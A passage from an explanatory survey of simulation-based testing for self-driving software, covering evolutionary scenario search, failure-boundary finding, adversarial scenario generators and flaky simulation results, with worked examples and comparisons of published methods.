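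|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 5 | 2 | 21.9 |
| B | 30 | 8 | 1 | 6.0 |
| C | 50 | 4 | 3 | 32.0 |
| D | 25 | 2 | 4 | 14.5 |

The algorithm keeps B and D, which came closest to a crash, and drops the others. Crossover then swaps their gaps. The first child, E, has D's gap of 25 meters with B's speed difference and start time, and its smallest distance is 1 meter. The second child, F, has B's gap with D's other values, and its smallest distance is 19.5 meters.

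The algorithm then mutates E and F. E's start time changes from 1 second to 1.5, and its smallest distance becomes −3 meters, which means a crash. F's speed difference changes from 2 to 3 meters per second, and its smallest distance falls to 13.9 meters. The next generation consists of B, D, E and F.

E is useful because the ego vehicle could have avoided the crash. It was 13 meters behind when the other car cut in, and braking at 6.4 m/s² instead of 4 would have been enough. The search found E partly by luck. If the mutation had moved the start time to 5 seconds, the ego vehicle would already have passed, and the other car would have pulled in behind it without a crash. With E's other values unchanged, crashes begin at a start time of about 1.1 seconds, and some searches look for that boundary between passing and failing the test.

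Keeping only the best half can make the population too uniform. Many programs therefore use roulette selection, in which a scenario's chance of surviving is proportional to its score. A weak scenario then occasionally survives, and one of its values may be useful in a later combination.

### AV-Fuzzer

*AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) applied this loop to Apollo, Baidu's driving system, and several later methods build on its design. Each scenario gives every background vehicle a timed sequence of maneuvers. At each step, a vehicle can follow its lane, change lanes, or adjust its speed toward a new target between 0 and 41 meters per second. Mutation replaces one maneuver with another. Crossover swaps whole vehicles between two scenarios, so a car that brakes ahead of the ego vehicle in one scenario can join a car that blocks the next lane in another.

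The score is the safety potential:

δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is the distance the ego vehicle can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop when braking as hard as is comfortable. With braking of 4 m/s², a car going 20 m/s needs 50 meters to stop. If a stationary car is 30 meters ahead, δ is −20 meters. A car going 5 m/s toward an obstacle 10 meters away needs only about 3 meters, so δ is about 7 meters. Distance alone would rank the second situation as more dangerous. The program calculates δ four times per simulated second, both along and across the road, and a scenario's fitness depends on the lowest value.

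AV-Fuzzer adds a local search and a restart to the basic loop. When a scenario comes close to a crash, the program pauses the main search, fills a new population with copies of that scenario, and mutates them at twice the usual rate for five generations. When the score stops improving, the program creates 1,000 random scenarios and restarts from the ones that differ most from all the scenarios it has tried. It measures the difference by comparing the vehicles' projected paths, which requires no simulation.

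The team tested Apollo 3.5 for ten hours each on a simulated freeway and a simulated city street. Apollo worked from simulated camera and laser data, so the tests included perception, unlike the Michigan tests of Autoware. Each simulation took 3.6 minutes on average, so only about 330 could run in the 20 hours. These simulations produced 13 crashes, more than either of two other methods found in the same time.

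Li and colleagues sorted the crashes into five types. In one, a car drifted slowly into Apollo's lane at 4.56 meters per second, but Apollo estimated its speed as zero and failed to predict its path. In another, Apollo mistook two cars driving side by side for a single car in the next lane, and kept accelerating until it was too late to stop. In a third, the car ahead hit a stationary vehicle and stopped abruptly. Apollo, traveling at 41 kilometers per hour, began to brake 7.3 meters away but needed at least 8.75 meters.

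Another 180 hours of searching produced 46 more crashes, all of the same five types. Li and colleagues describe this as saturation. It could mean that Apollo had only five kinds of fault in this traffic, or that the search could not reach any others. Later searches have found more types in Apollo, so the second explanation is at least partly right.

As worded, the paper reports that removing the local search makes the program faster, changing the average time between crashes by a factor of about 1.8. This is probably a slip, because the surrounding argument only makes sense if removing the local search makes the program slower.

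### What the encoding leaves out

A search can only find failures that its encoding can express. In the example worked by hand, the other car never brakes after cutting in, because none of the three numbers describes braking. If a driving system handles the cut-in but would hit a car that brakes immediately afterwards, the search will never find that failure.

*DriveFuzz* (2022) reports 34 bugs in driving software and argues that AV-Fuzzer would inevitably miss 26 of them. AV-Fuzzer varies only the paths of two nearby vehicles and checks only for collisions between vehicles. It can't produce many of the scenarios in DriveFuzz, and it wouldn't record a failure if the car hit a pedestrian or ran a red light. The argument is based on reading AV-Fuzzer's code, not on testing both programs on all 34 bugs, but it doesn't depend on how well either one searches.

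Methods before *scenoRITA* (Huai et al.) often used a small, fixed number of obstacles that followed fixed paths specified by hand. *scenoRITA*'s encoding lets every property of an obstacle evolve, within the traffic laws.

A richer encoding makes the search harder, however. If two vehicles each choose among three actions every second for 20 seconds, there are 3⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁹, possible timetables. At 3.6 minutes per simulation, a tester can try only a few hundred a day, so the score has to guide the search very well.

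### When the score gives no guidance

The score can guide the search only if small changes to a scenario affect it. Suppose a background vehicle starts 300 meters behind the ego vehicle and travels at the same speed. Braking for a moment, or changing lanes at the sixth second instead of the fifth, barely changes the smallest distance between them. Nearly every mutation gets the same score, so selection is random until a lucky series of changes brings the two vehicles close together. The same thing happens when two cars cross an intersection 40 seconds apart.

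*PAFOT* (2024) points out that AV-Fuzzer and similar methods spend much of their time just getting vehicles near the ego vehicle. It instead uses a grid of nine positions centered on the ego vehicle. The genes specify which position each background vehicle moves to, so the vehicles stay close throughout. This makes PAFOT poorly suited to dangers that approach from far away, such as a car speeding toward an intersection.

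A score can also be a poor measure of danger. Two cars that pass safely in neighboring lanes may be only a meter or two apart, closer than the cars in scenario B. If the score were distance in any direction, the search would rank this harmless pass above a dangerous cut-in. *DriveFuzz* makes a related criticism of AV-Fuzzer, which favors scenarios in which other vehicles get close but ignores the physical state of the tested car. AV-Fuzzer would therefore score a car skidding on an empty road as safe.

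*Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures* compared three scores for guiding a search for cases in which two functions of a car, such as cruise control and emergency braking, interfere with each other. Two were standard scores, one rewarding tests that covered more of the software and the other rewarding tests that came closer to a failure. The third was designed for such conflicts. In two versions of an industrial system, searches using the third score found more than twice as many conflicts as searches using either standard score.

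A tester can train a model to score scenarios instead of writing a formula. *SimADFuzz* (2024) uses a neural network that takes the sequence of scenes in a scenario and predicts the probability of a violation. Its score can reflect how a situation developed, unlike a score based only on the smallest distance. But the network may give a low score to a kind of failure that was missing from its training examples.

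### Several goals at once

Testers usually want scenarios that are both dangerous and different from those they already have. Pareto selection ranks one scenario above another only if the first is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Testers therefore don't have to decide in advance how to weigh difference against danger, as they would if they added the two scores together.

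The next table shows four scenarios with two goals, a small distance and a large difference from earlier scenarios.

| Scenario | Smallest distance (m) | Difference from earlier scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 10 |
| Q | 5 | 40 |
| R | 6 | 30 |
| S | 12 | 60 |

Q beats R on both goals. None of P, Q and S beats another, because among the three, the closer a scenario is to a crash, the less original it is. P, Q and S therefore form the first front, and R forms the second. A search for danger alone would probably discard S, but here it survives, and its descendants may lead to a new kind of crash.

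The most widely used algorithm of this type is NSGA-II. It fills the next generation front by front. If the last front has more scenarios than fit, it keeps those with the fewest others close to them in score, so that the survivors are spread out. With many goals, though, nearly every scenario is best at something, so the ranking has little effect.

*MOSAT* (2022) tested Apollo using a search with several goals. It also introduced motif patterns, short sequences of maneuvers that tend to be difficult for a driving system, such as overtaking, cutting in and braking. MOSAT can insert a whole sequence at once, while AV-Fuzzer has to assemble it one mutation at a time, and the first steps may not improve the score. MOSAT found 11 types of safety violation in Apollo, six more than earlier techniques on the same road. It also ran scenarios from several parallel searches one after another in the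 simulator to test Apollo over longer drives.

### Saving simulations

Simulations take up nearly all the time in an evolutionary search. Crossover and mutation take a fraction of a second, but scoring 100 new scenarios at 3.6 minutes each takes six hours. A surrogate model, trained on the scenarios already simulated, can shorten this by predicting how a test will end from the scenario's values. If the program then simulates only the ten most promising of the 100, that generation takes 36 minutes.

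NSGA2-SM (2016), the earliest method in the survey by Zhong and colleagues, was used to test a system that warns drivers of a collision ahead. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) explains that NSGA2-SM trains neural networks to predict how a scenario will score on each goal, and uses the predictions to rank candidates before simulating them. The 2021 paper's own method uses a neural network to choose which scenarios to start from.

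*Causality-driven Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Guerriero and colleagues, 2024) replaces the network with a causal model of how each property of a scenario influences the outcome. The method queries this model for promising tests and simulates only those. On the driving system Pylot, it exposed more violations than several existing search methods, and did so more efficiently.

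A surrogate trained on known failures may send the search back to them. If all the crashes so far came from cut-ins, the surrogate may predict that an unusual left turn is safe, and the program will never simulate it. Simulating a few randomly chosen candidates, whatever the surrogate predicts, gives some protection against this.

### Near-conflicts first, collisions second

A search can also waste simulations by finding the same crash repeatedly. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran AV-Fuzzer for *From Conflicts to Collisions*, scenarios that were already close to a crash scored best, so they became the parents of the next generation, and their children crashed in the same way. Over one stretch of 100 search steps, each group of related crashes contained only one type of crash.

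A method published in February 2026 searches in two stages. The first stage looks for conflicts, which are much more common than near-crashes. A conflict occurs when two vehicles reach the same place within three seconds of each other. If they arrive between three and 15 seconds apart, it is a spatial conflict, and the program tries to bring their arrivals within three seconds of each other.

The genes are a speed and an action (straight, left or right) for each background vehicle in every second. The score in the first stage is the number of conflicts with the ego vehicle. To turn a spatial conflict into a conflict, the program changes the background vehicle's speed by 1 meter per second from the start of the scenario to the meeting place. It speeds the vehicle up if the ego vehicle gets there first and slows it down otherwise. A vehicle that takes 20 seconds to arrive at 10 meters per second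 would arrive 1.8 seconds earlier at 11. It would take four such changes to reduce an eight-second gap between the two arrivals to less than three seconds. This guides the search long before the vehicles come close, although a vehicle with no conflicts of either kind still mutates at random.

After five rounds, the scenario with the most conflicts goes to the second stage, which tries for five rounds to turn its conflicts into collisions. Half the time the program picks the conflict with the shortest time difference, and otherwise it picks one at random. It then makes the background vehicle brake or accelerate shortly before the meeting place. If there is no collision, the score is

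F = average of (3 − Δt) + (3 − Δt_min)

where Δt is the time difference in each conflict and Δt_min is the smallest of them. With differences of 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 seconds, the score is 1.5 + 2.5, or 4. The formula has an odd side effect. Adding a fourth, very mild conflict of 2.9 seconds lowers the score to 3.65, although the scenario is no safer.

Chen and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0 on a long straight road with two background vehicles. They ran each method three times, for 1,600 search steps each time, and counted only collisions that the ego vehicle caused. The table shows the averages.

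| | Two-stage search | AV-Fuzzer | MOSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 310 | 302 | 266 |
| Types of collision | 11 | 5 | 9 |
| Steps to the first collision | 12 | 13 | 7 |
| Steps to find all its types | 1,045 | 699 | 802 |

The two-stage search and AV-Fuzzer found almost the same number of collisions, but the two-stage search found twice as many types. Its lead over MOSAT is less certain, because its three runs found 9, 12 and 11 types, and the lowest of these only equaled MOSAT's average. In the best run, three of the types appeared in quick succession around step 1,200, all descended from one scenario in which a car changed lanes and then drove straight on. A run that never produced that scenario might have found three fewer types.

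A second experiment put the ego vehicle at random places on a map of San Francisco with three background vehicles. It compared the two-stage search with Legend, which uses a large language model to turn real accident reports into scenarios and then searches for variations. The two-stage search found 178 collisions of 13 types on average, and Legend found 110 of 11 types. Legend reached its first collision sooner, after 11 steps instead of 20, probably because it starts from situations that have already caused accidents. Chen and colleagues don't claim that their method is better than Legend, since more varied accident reports could improve Legend's results.

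The team also removed parts of their method to see what each contributed. Without the first stage, the straight-road search found 197 collisions of seven types. When random mutations also replaced the targeted ones, it found 123 collisions of four types. Both parts seem to matter, and the search with targeted mutations alone found more types than AV-Fuzzer did.

The definition of a conflict is so broad that it includes following another car at a normal distance, since the follower reaches every place about two seconds after the car ahead. The number of conflicts is therefore a poor measure of danger, but that may be an advantage in the first stage, because the aim is to collect many ways for vehicles to meet.

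The counts of collision types depend on human judgment, since the team sorted the collisions by watching how the vehicles moved. Raw collision counts are even harder to compare between studies. AV-Fuzzer caused a collision in about 19% of its steps here, but in only about 2% of its simulations in the original 200-hour experiment, which used a different version of Apollo, a different road and different starting positions.

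### Several self-driving cars in one scenario

In all these searches, the background vehicles follow a script. Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* that this misses failures that arise when two self-driving cars react to each other. In their opening example, a car easily avoids a scripted vehicle. When the same driving system controls both cars, and their starting points and destinations are unchanged, each adjusts to the other and they collide. Such encounters will become more common as fleets grow.

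EVITA, a method published in July 2026, puts the driving system under test in every car. The genes are each car's starting position, speed and destination, plus the timing of any traffic lights. Mutation can move a car by up to 50 meters, send it to a different lane, or add or remove a car. The search therefore can't directly make a car cut in, but it can set up traffic in which the driving system might do so.

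EVITA uses NSGA-II with three goals, none of which involves collisions. The first is to have as many interactions as possible. An interaction occurs when a car changes its planned path, probably because of another car, a traffic light or a sign. The second is variety. The program sorts interactions by the direction in which the plan changed, such as backward, or forward and to the left, and compares the counts with those of every earlier scenario. The third is to use as few cars as possible, which makes a failure easier to understand.

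Cavaleri and colleagues compared EVITA with DoppelTest, an earlier search that also uses several self-driving cars but scores scenarios directly by collisions and traffic violations. They repeated every experiment ten times. They first tested FrenetiX, an open-source motion planner, on copies of five real highways and suburban roads. Each search ran for three hours per road, long enough for 200 to 400 scenarios with two to eight cars. EVITA found more kinds of collision than DoppelTest on all five roads. It also found more collisions in total on four of them, and on the fifth, a road in Cologne, the difference was not statistically significant.

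The second system was Apollo, tested with two to five cars on a copy of a street in Sunnyvale, California, that has one intersection with traffic lights and one with stop signs. EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 kinds, and DoppelTest found 30 of four kinds. The paper doesn't make clear whether these are totals for all ten repetitions. EVITA also found more speeding and traffic-light violations, and slightly more failures at stop signs. The settings list a budget of 24 hours, but the text gives 12, which fits the 470 to 570 scenarios per search at 76 to 92 seconds each.

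Cavaleri and colleagues conclude that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. The results for FrenetiX fit this, but those for Apollo do not. On Apollo, EVITA and DoppelTest produced about the same number of interactions, and DoppelTest's were slightly more varied, yet EVITA found more than three times as many kinds of collision. One possible explanation is that DoppelTest, which rewards violations directly, kept returning to the ones it had already found.

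The 14 kinds are also not comparable with Chen and colleagues' 11 or 13 types. EVITA sorts collisions automatically by which part of the car was hit, the relative speed in steps of 10 kilometers per hour, and the angle. This makes the count repeatable, but it measures differences between crashes, not between the faults that caused them. Collisions at 19 and 21 kilometers per hour count as different kinds even if the same bug caused both, and similar impacts count as one kind even if unrelated bugs caused them.

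## How is the boundary between safe and failing scenarios found?

A crash proves that a driving system can fail, but not how far it was from passing. Some testers therefore search for the failure boundary, the set of scenarios at which a small change turns a pass into a failure. In practice they look for boundary pairs. Two scenarios x and y form a boundary pair if

distance(x, y) ≤ δ, and the system passes x but fails y

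where δ is a small distance chosen by the tester.

An engineer usually learns more from the boundary than from the worst crash. Suppose a search finds that the ego vehicle crashes when another car cuts in three meters ahead at a much lower speed. Nearly any car would crash there, and the ego vehicle would probably still crash after a software update. If the engineer knows that crashes begin when the gap falls below 16 meters, they can look up how often human drivers cut in closer than that and check whether the update moved the boundary to 14 meters or to 18.

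### Halving the interval

The simplest way to find a boundary is binary search. In the previous section's cut-in example, the driving system reacts after one second and then brakes at 4 m/s². Suppose it is traveling 8 m/s faster than the other car, and the tester knows that it crashes if the gap at the cut-in is 5 meters and passes if the gap is 25 meters. The tester tries the midpoint, keeps the half of the interval whose ends have different outcomes, and repeats.

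| Simulation | Gap tested (m) | Result | Remaining interval (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | crash | 15 to 25 |
| 2 | 20 | pass | 15 to 20 |
| 3 | 17.5 | pass | 15 to 17.5 |
| 4 | 16.25 | pass | 15 to 16.25 |
| 5 | 15.63 | crash | 15.63 to 16.25 |
| 6 | 15.94 | crash | 15.94 to 16.25 |

Six simulations narrow the interval from 20 meters to 0.31 meters, while testing the whole range in steps of 0.31 meters would take more than 60. The true boundary is 16 meters, because the ego vehicle gains 8 meters while reacting and 8 more while braking.

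Binary search assumes that the outcome changes only once between the two ends, and that the same scenario always has the same outcome. Even the simple cut-in example can break the first assumption. If the ego vehicle starts 25 meters behind, a cut-in is harmless after one second, causes a crash after two, and is harmless again after five, when the ego vehicle has gone by. A tester who tried only one second and five seconds would see two safe outcomes and have no reason to test the times in between.

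Real driving software can fail in easier scenarios and pass harder ones. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) placed a vending machine and two waste bins at the edge of a simulated road and moved them farther into it in steps. TFv6, a driving system based on a neural network, did not drive past them in 20 of 36 runs, including some in which nothing stuck out into its lane. It passed cleanly in every run only at the position where the objects stuck out farthest. Bulat and colleagues think it was reacting to the clutter rather than to the space left.

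In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) rely on the single-crossing assumption to avoid searching at all. They use a car's braking and acceleration to calculate the hardest situations in which it could still merge, cross a junction or follow the road safely. A well-designed system that passes these should pass all the easier ones. Tests around these situations exposed accidents and traffic violations in four open-source driving systems, including Apollo and Autoware. The accidents happened mainly because the software overestimated what the car could do when it switched from approaching cautiously to crossing. But software with a fault that appears only in a narrow range of easier situations could pass the hardest ones and still fail in that range.

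### Evolving pairs of roads

Binary search needs a line to search along, and a tester often doesn't know which line to choose. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) introduced DeepJanus, which instead evolves pairs of scenarios until one member passes and the other fails. Riccio and Tonella tested a neural network that steers a car from camera images on an otherwise empty two-lane road. Each scenario is a road shape defined by ten points joined with a smooth curve.

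The search starts from roads on which the car stays in its lane. DeepJanus copies a road twice and shifts a point on one copy to make a pair. It then uses NSGA-II, the multi-goal algorithm described in the previous section, with mutation but no crossover. The first goal is to maximize

f₁ = distance to the nearest stored pair − k × distance between the two roads

where k is a constant. This favors pairs whose members are alike but which differ from the pairs already found. The second goal is to minimize

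f₂ = m₁ × m₂ if the product is positive, and −1 otherwise

where m is the car's smallest margin on each road, meaning half the width of the lane minus the car's distance from the lane's center. The margin is negative if the car leaves the lane. If the margins are 0.5 and 0.2 meters, f₂ is 0.1. If they are 0.5 and −0.1 meters, the pair straddles the boundary and gets the best score, −1. Two failures also have a positive product, which shrinks as either road gets closer to the limit, so the score draws pairs toward the boundary from both sides.

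DeepJanus stores boundary pairs in an archive. If a new pair is very similar to a stored one, DeepJanus keeps only the pair whose two roads are more alike. The program also regularly replaces some of the worst pairs with new ones made from the starting roads, in case the search is stuck.

Riccio and Tonella compared two versions of the network, one trained on a single wavy road and the other on that road and 30 varied ones. They counted a failure as important only if the road met American design guidelines, which require curves to have a radius of at least 47 feet at the car's speed of 15 miles per hour. For the poorly trained network, 56 of the 229 failing roads at the boundary met the guidelines. For the well-trained one, only 1 of 142 did, and it exceeded the minimum radius by less than five inches.

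The boundaries show a difference between the networks that a count of failures would miss. Both networks failed on plenty of roads, but only one failed on many legitimate ones. This result covers only the roads that the search tried, in clear weather and without traffic. Riccio and Tonella also summarized each boundary by its average distance from a straight road, but this distinguished the networks less well. For the failing roads, the averages were 57.2 and 55.6, a difference that could be due to chance.

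### Changing the car's starting state

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*, keep the road fixed and change the car's starting position, direction and speed. They point out that most testing programs discard a scenario once the system passes it, although the car might have failed on the same road from a slightly different state. Their program, GenBo, searches for such states on a track that the system can drive without error.

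Each quantity has its own tolerance, which avoids having to decide how many meters equal one kilometer per hour. Two states count as close if they differ by at most 0.4 meters, 3 kilometers per hour and 7.2 degrees. The system passes if it then keeps the car in its lane for 12.5 seconds.

GenBo takes a state from a lap driven by an autopilot and makes a slightly harder copy. If the driving system being tested passes from both states, GenBo mutates the pair three times and simulates only the last pair. Each mutation moves the car farther from the center of the lane, speeds it up, or turns it more sharply away from the direction of the road. If the system now fails from both states, GenBo runs a binary search back through the sequence to find a boundary pair, in which the system passes from one state and fails from the other. If it still passes from both, the mutations continue. GenBo archives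 each boundary pair and restarts the search from a new state, 40 times in all.

In one pair of scenarios that GenBo found, the car starts in the same place, facing the same direction, but it stays in its lane at about 24 kilometers per hour and leaves it at about 27.

Biagiola and Tonella tested the autopilot and four neural networks saved at different stages of training. GenBo found 6.11 boundary pairs per search on average. A simple evolutionary algorithm, which keeps one pair and replaces it whenever a mutation takes the car farther from the center of the lane, found 1.82. The pairs could also be used to rank the networks. The best network recovered in 98% of runs started from states where the weakest had failed, while the weakest recovered in only 5% of runs started from states where the best had failed.

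Biagiola and Tonella then used the pairs to retrain the networks. The autopilot drove from each failing state, the program recorded its steering, and the network learned from these recordings along with its original data. On eight other tracks, one network's average success rate rose from 8.75% to 32.76%, and another's from 18.75% to 32.50%. The gains were uneven, and each network still failed every time on three of the tracks. Retraining with the simple algorithm's pairs raised the rates only to 22.78% and 19.52%, but that algorithm had found far fewer pairs. They did not retrain the networks on an equal amount of extra ordinary driving, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the boundary pairs rather than from having more data.

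### Between the physical limit and the system's limit

A scenario can have two boundaries, one for the driving system under test and one for any car at all. In the cut-in example, the system crashes when the gap is under 16 meters. A car that reacted instantly and braked at 8 m/s² would need only 4 meters. Between 4 and 16 meters, the crash is physically avoidable, but this system does not avoid it.

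*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches for scenarios in this band. It uses reinforcement learning to train a network that controls the attacking vehicle. It is not an evolutionary method, because it has no population of scenarios to mutate or combine.

It estimates the band with two scores, calculated at every time step. The first, σ, measures how far the situation is from a physically unavoidable crash. For two vehicles traveling in the same direction, the program calculates the gap that the rear one needs if both brake as hard as they can with no reaction time:

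d = max[ v_r²/(2a_r) − v_f²/(2a_f), (v_r − v_f)²/(2(a_r − a_f)) ]

Here v is speed, a is maximum braking, and r and f stand for the rear and front vehicles. The first term compares their stopping distances. The second matters when the rear vehicle can brake harder, because the gap may then be smallest before either vehicle has stopped. The program does a similar calculation for sideways motion and accounts for the distance the ego vehicle could gain by steering. A σ below zero is supposed to mean that neither braking nor steering could prevent a crash.

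The second score, Φ, is the risk that this particular driving system will crash. A small neural network learns to estimate it from simulated runs. Because crashes are rare in the data, the network also gets a signal at every step from the distance to the nearest attacker.

The program trains the attacker to maximize Φ while keeping σ above a threshold, ε. If σ is below ε at the current or next step, the program trains the attacker to raise σ, and otherwise to raise Φ. Ruan and colleagues apply this rule at each step because an average over the whole run could hide a brief but impossible moment. They also move ε repeatedly through eight values from 0 to 0.35 so that the attacker explores the whole band, not just its most extreme edge. The table shows how often runs ended in a collision in some of the scenarios.

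| Required margin ε | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 37.6% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 25.8% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 10.7% |
| 0.3 to 0.35 | 7.0% |
| 0.35 | 0% |

Collisions become less frequent as the attacker has to leave more room, and the band ends at about 0.35 for the system used in training.

Ruan and colleagues compared ScenePilot with seven other generators on eight kinds of traffic situation. Its scenarios caused collisions in 89.3% of runs on average, compared with 83.1% for ChatScene, the next best generator. For each route, the researchers kept the ten most dangerous of 3,000 training runs, so these are rates for selected scenarios. The tested drivers also received only four numbers (the distance to the next point on the route, the car's speed, its rate of turning, and whether a vehicle was in front), so they couldn't see a car approaching from the side.

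Better drivers crashed much less often. ScenePilot generated 100 left-turn scenarios against the CARLA simulator's built-in autopilot. The autopilot crashed in 11% of them, and two neural networks with much fuller input crashed in 15% and 16%. ScenePilot still caused more crashes than KING, an earlier generator, whose scenarios made the same three drivers crash in 9%, 0% and 4% of cases.

The "physical limit" is also below what a real car can do, because the settings cap braking at 3 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 4 m/s² for the attacker. If the ego vehicle is going 20 meters per second behind an attacker going 12, the formula requires a gap of about 49 meters. If the ego vehicle could brake at 7 m/s², which is possible on a dry road, the required gap would be about 11 meters. ScenePilot thus counts many crashes as unavoidable, and steers its search away from them, even though a real car could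 prevent them by braking hard. On the other hand, σ doesn't account for the road edge or other traffic, so it may give credit for steering into a space that isn't free.

Ruan and colleagues also trained one of the limited drivers on ScenePilot's scenarios. Its collision rate on routes not used in training fell from 85.4% to 7.2%, compared with 13.4% after training on ChatScene's scenarios. Long training can teach a car to avoid crashes by stopping, so they reported the saved version with the fewest collisions among those that completed more than 30% of the route, which makes the rates after training best cases.

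### A learned limit

Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, learn the physical limit from data. They define the largest feasible region as the set of states from which at least one way of driving stays safe:

V(s) = min over driving policies of [ max over time of h ], with s feasible if V(s) ≤ 0

The function h is negative while every other vehicle is farther away than a set distance and positive when one is closer. V is the highest value h reaches under the best possible driving. The program estimates V from recorded runs by several simulated drivers. While the ego vehicle is inside the region, the attacker is rewarded for getting in its way. Once the ego vehicle leaves the region, or is about to, training pushes the attacker to let it back in.

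At intersections in one simulated town, a capable rule-based driver collided in 5.0% of FREA's scenarios, 37.5% when FREA's attacker was trained without the feasibility signal, and 76.67% of KING's scenarios. A low rate is a success for FREA, which aims to produce near misses that a good driver survives. Its rate can't be compared with ScenePilot's 89.3%, which came from trying to make much weaker drivers crash.

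FREA's region is defined by a minimum over all possible ways of driving, so the definition doesn't depend on a particular driving system, although Ruan and colleagues criticize the region for such a dependence. The estimate of the region does depend on the recorded drivers. If none of them ever swerved onto a free shoulder, the program has little basis for predicting that this would work. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the region changes with the training settings, which they attribute to limited data. ScenePilot's formula doesn't have this instability, but its result depends on manually set braking limits.

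### Boundaries with many dimensions

The boundary is a point when there is one variable and a curve when there are two. In the cut-in example, the smallest safe gap is v + v²/8 meters, where v is the difference in speed, so it grows from 6 meters at 4 meters per second to 30 meters at 12. Finding this curve at ten speeds takes ten binary searches, or 60 simulations. If the tester adds a third variable with ten values, such as how hard the other car brakes after cutting in, the search takes 600 simulations. With six variables, it takes 600,000.

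A surrogate model can also reduce the number of simulations needed to find the boundary. In *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019) used Gaussian process classification for a car approaching a traffic jam. This technique assumes that similar scenarios tend to have similar outcomes, and predicts the probability of failure for scenarios that haven't been run. The tester can then choose to simulate scenarios where that probability is near one half.

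*Life-long Learning and Testing for Automated Vehicles via Adaptive Scenario Sampling* (2024) treats each simulation as covering a sphere of similar scenarios and moves the spheres first into unexplored space near known dangerous cases. Its experiment has only three variables, which stay constant during a scenario to keep the space small.

Evolutionary search samples the boundary rather than trying to map all of it. DeepJanus collects pairs of similar roads spread along the boundary, where the car drives safely on one road in each pair and fails on the other. A road with one fixed point and nine movable ones has 18 adjustable coordinates, so a few hundred pairs leave most of the boundary unexplored.

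### When the same scenario has different outcomes

Simulated tests can be flaky, meaning that the same test sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nothing has changed. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) repeated scenarios with cars and pedestrians in the CARLA simulator and found that positions strayed from their average by up to 59 centimeters. That is nearly twice the width of the interval the binary search reached after six steps. The variation stayed within a centimeter only when the computer was at most 75% busy and each run ended at the first collision.

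Estimates of how many tests are flaky vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) puts the share at 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of a failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky. In an experiment by Bulat and colleagues, five runs of one scenario with the same random seed produced two outcomes. The runs were identical until a collision, after which the physics engine diverged.

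The physics engine is one possible cause. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), which studies a small mobile robot, also lists arithmetic rounding, the order in which the computer handles events, image processing, and delays in the controller and its communications. Some of these would also affect a real car, though not necessarily by the same amount.

Flaky results are likely to be most common near the boundary, where a few centimeters can change the outcome. Biagiola and Tonella call boundary pairs "inherently flaky". GenBo therefore reruns each new pair three times and keeps it if it straddles the boundary at least twice. It later reruns each stored pair ten times, but keeps a pair even if it straddles the boundary in only one of those runs.

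A single odd result can mislead a binary search. Suppose the ego vehicle crashes in 90% of runs at a gap of 15 meters, but the search's first simulation at that gap is one of the 10% that pass. The search then tests only smaller gaps. If those runs all crash, it reports a boundary between 14.7 and 15 meters, an interval as narrow as a correct search would produce.

Two common remedies for flaky tests work badly for finding the boundary because they tend to remove the scenarios closest to it, although they make the remaining results more reliable. The 2022 study discarded its flaky tests. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes running tests in two simulators and giving priority to those with the same outcome in both.

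The alternative is to treat the boundary as a range of probabilities. Bulat and colleagues define it as the point at which the system passes half the time, and find it by fitting a curve:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(x − x*)))

Here x is the variable being changed, x* is the boundary, and β is how sharply the outcome changes there. In one experiment, x was the width of the gap between two parked cars, which shrank from 3.64 meters to zero in 12 steps, with three runs at each. From these 36 runs, the boundary for TFv6 was estimated at 2.84 meters, with a 95% interval from 2.59 to 3.14.

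They fitted a separate curve for whether the system tried to drive through. For TFv6 the two boundaries were two centimeters apart, so it usually stopped when it couldn't fit. SimLingo, another neural network, needed 3.38 meters to get through cleanly but tried at every width, even when the parked cars blocked the road completely. At the blocked widths, it still got the highest average of any system on a standard driving score, because the score rewards progress along the route and SimLingo kept trying to move forward.

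Measuring probabilities takes many more simulations. Estimating a pass rate near one half to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 runs. The driving scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes each. Testing a single gap 96 times would therefore take about 21 hours on one simulator.

The halfway point is also the easiest point to find, but it isn't the most important one for safety. Suppose the cut-in boundary is at 16 meters and β is 2 per meter. The chance of a crash is one half at 16 meters and falls to one in a thousand only at about 19.5 meters. The 19.5-meter figure depends on the curve having the right shape far from the boundary, and checking it directly would take tens of thousands of runs.

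## Does evolutionary search find more kinds of failure than other methods?

Evolutionary search usually causes more crashes than random sampling, but it does not always find more kinds of failure. *LeGEND* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared random sampling with AV-Fuzzer, the evolutionary search described earlier, running 1,400 simulations of each on Apollo, Baidu's driving system. AV-Fuzzer caused 297 crashes and random sampling caused 64. AV-Fuzzer's crashes fell into four types, based on what the vehicles had been doing beforehand, and random sampling's fell into two.

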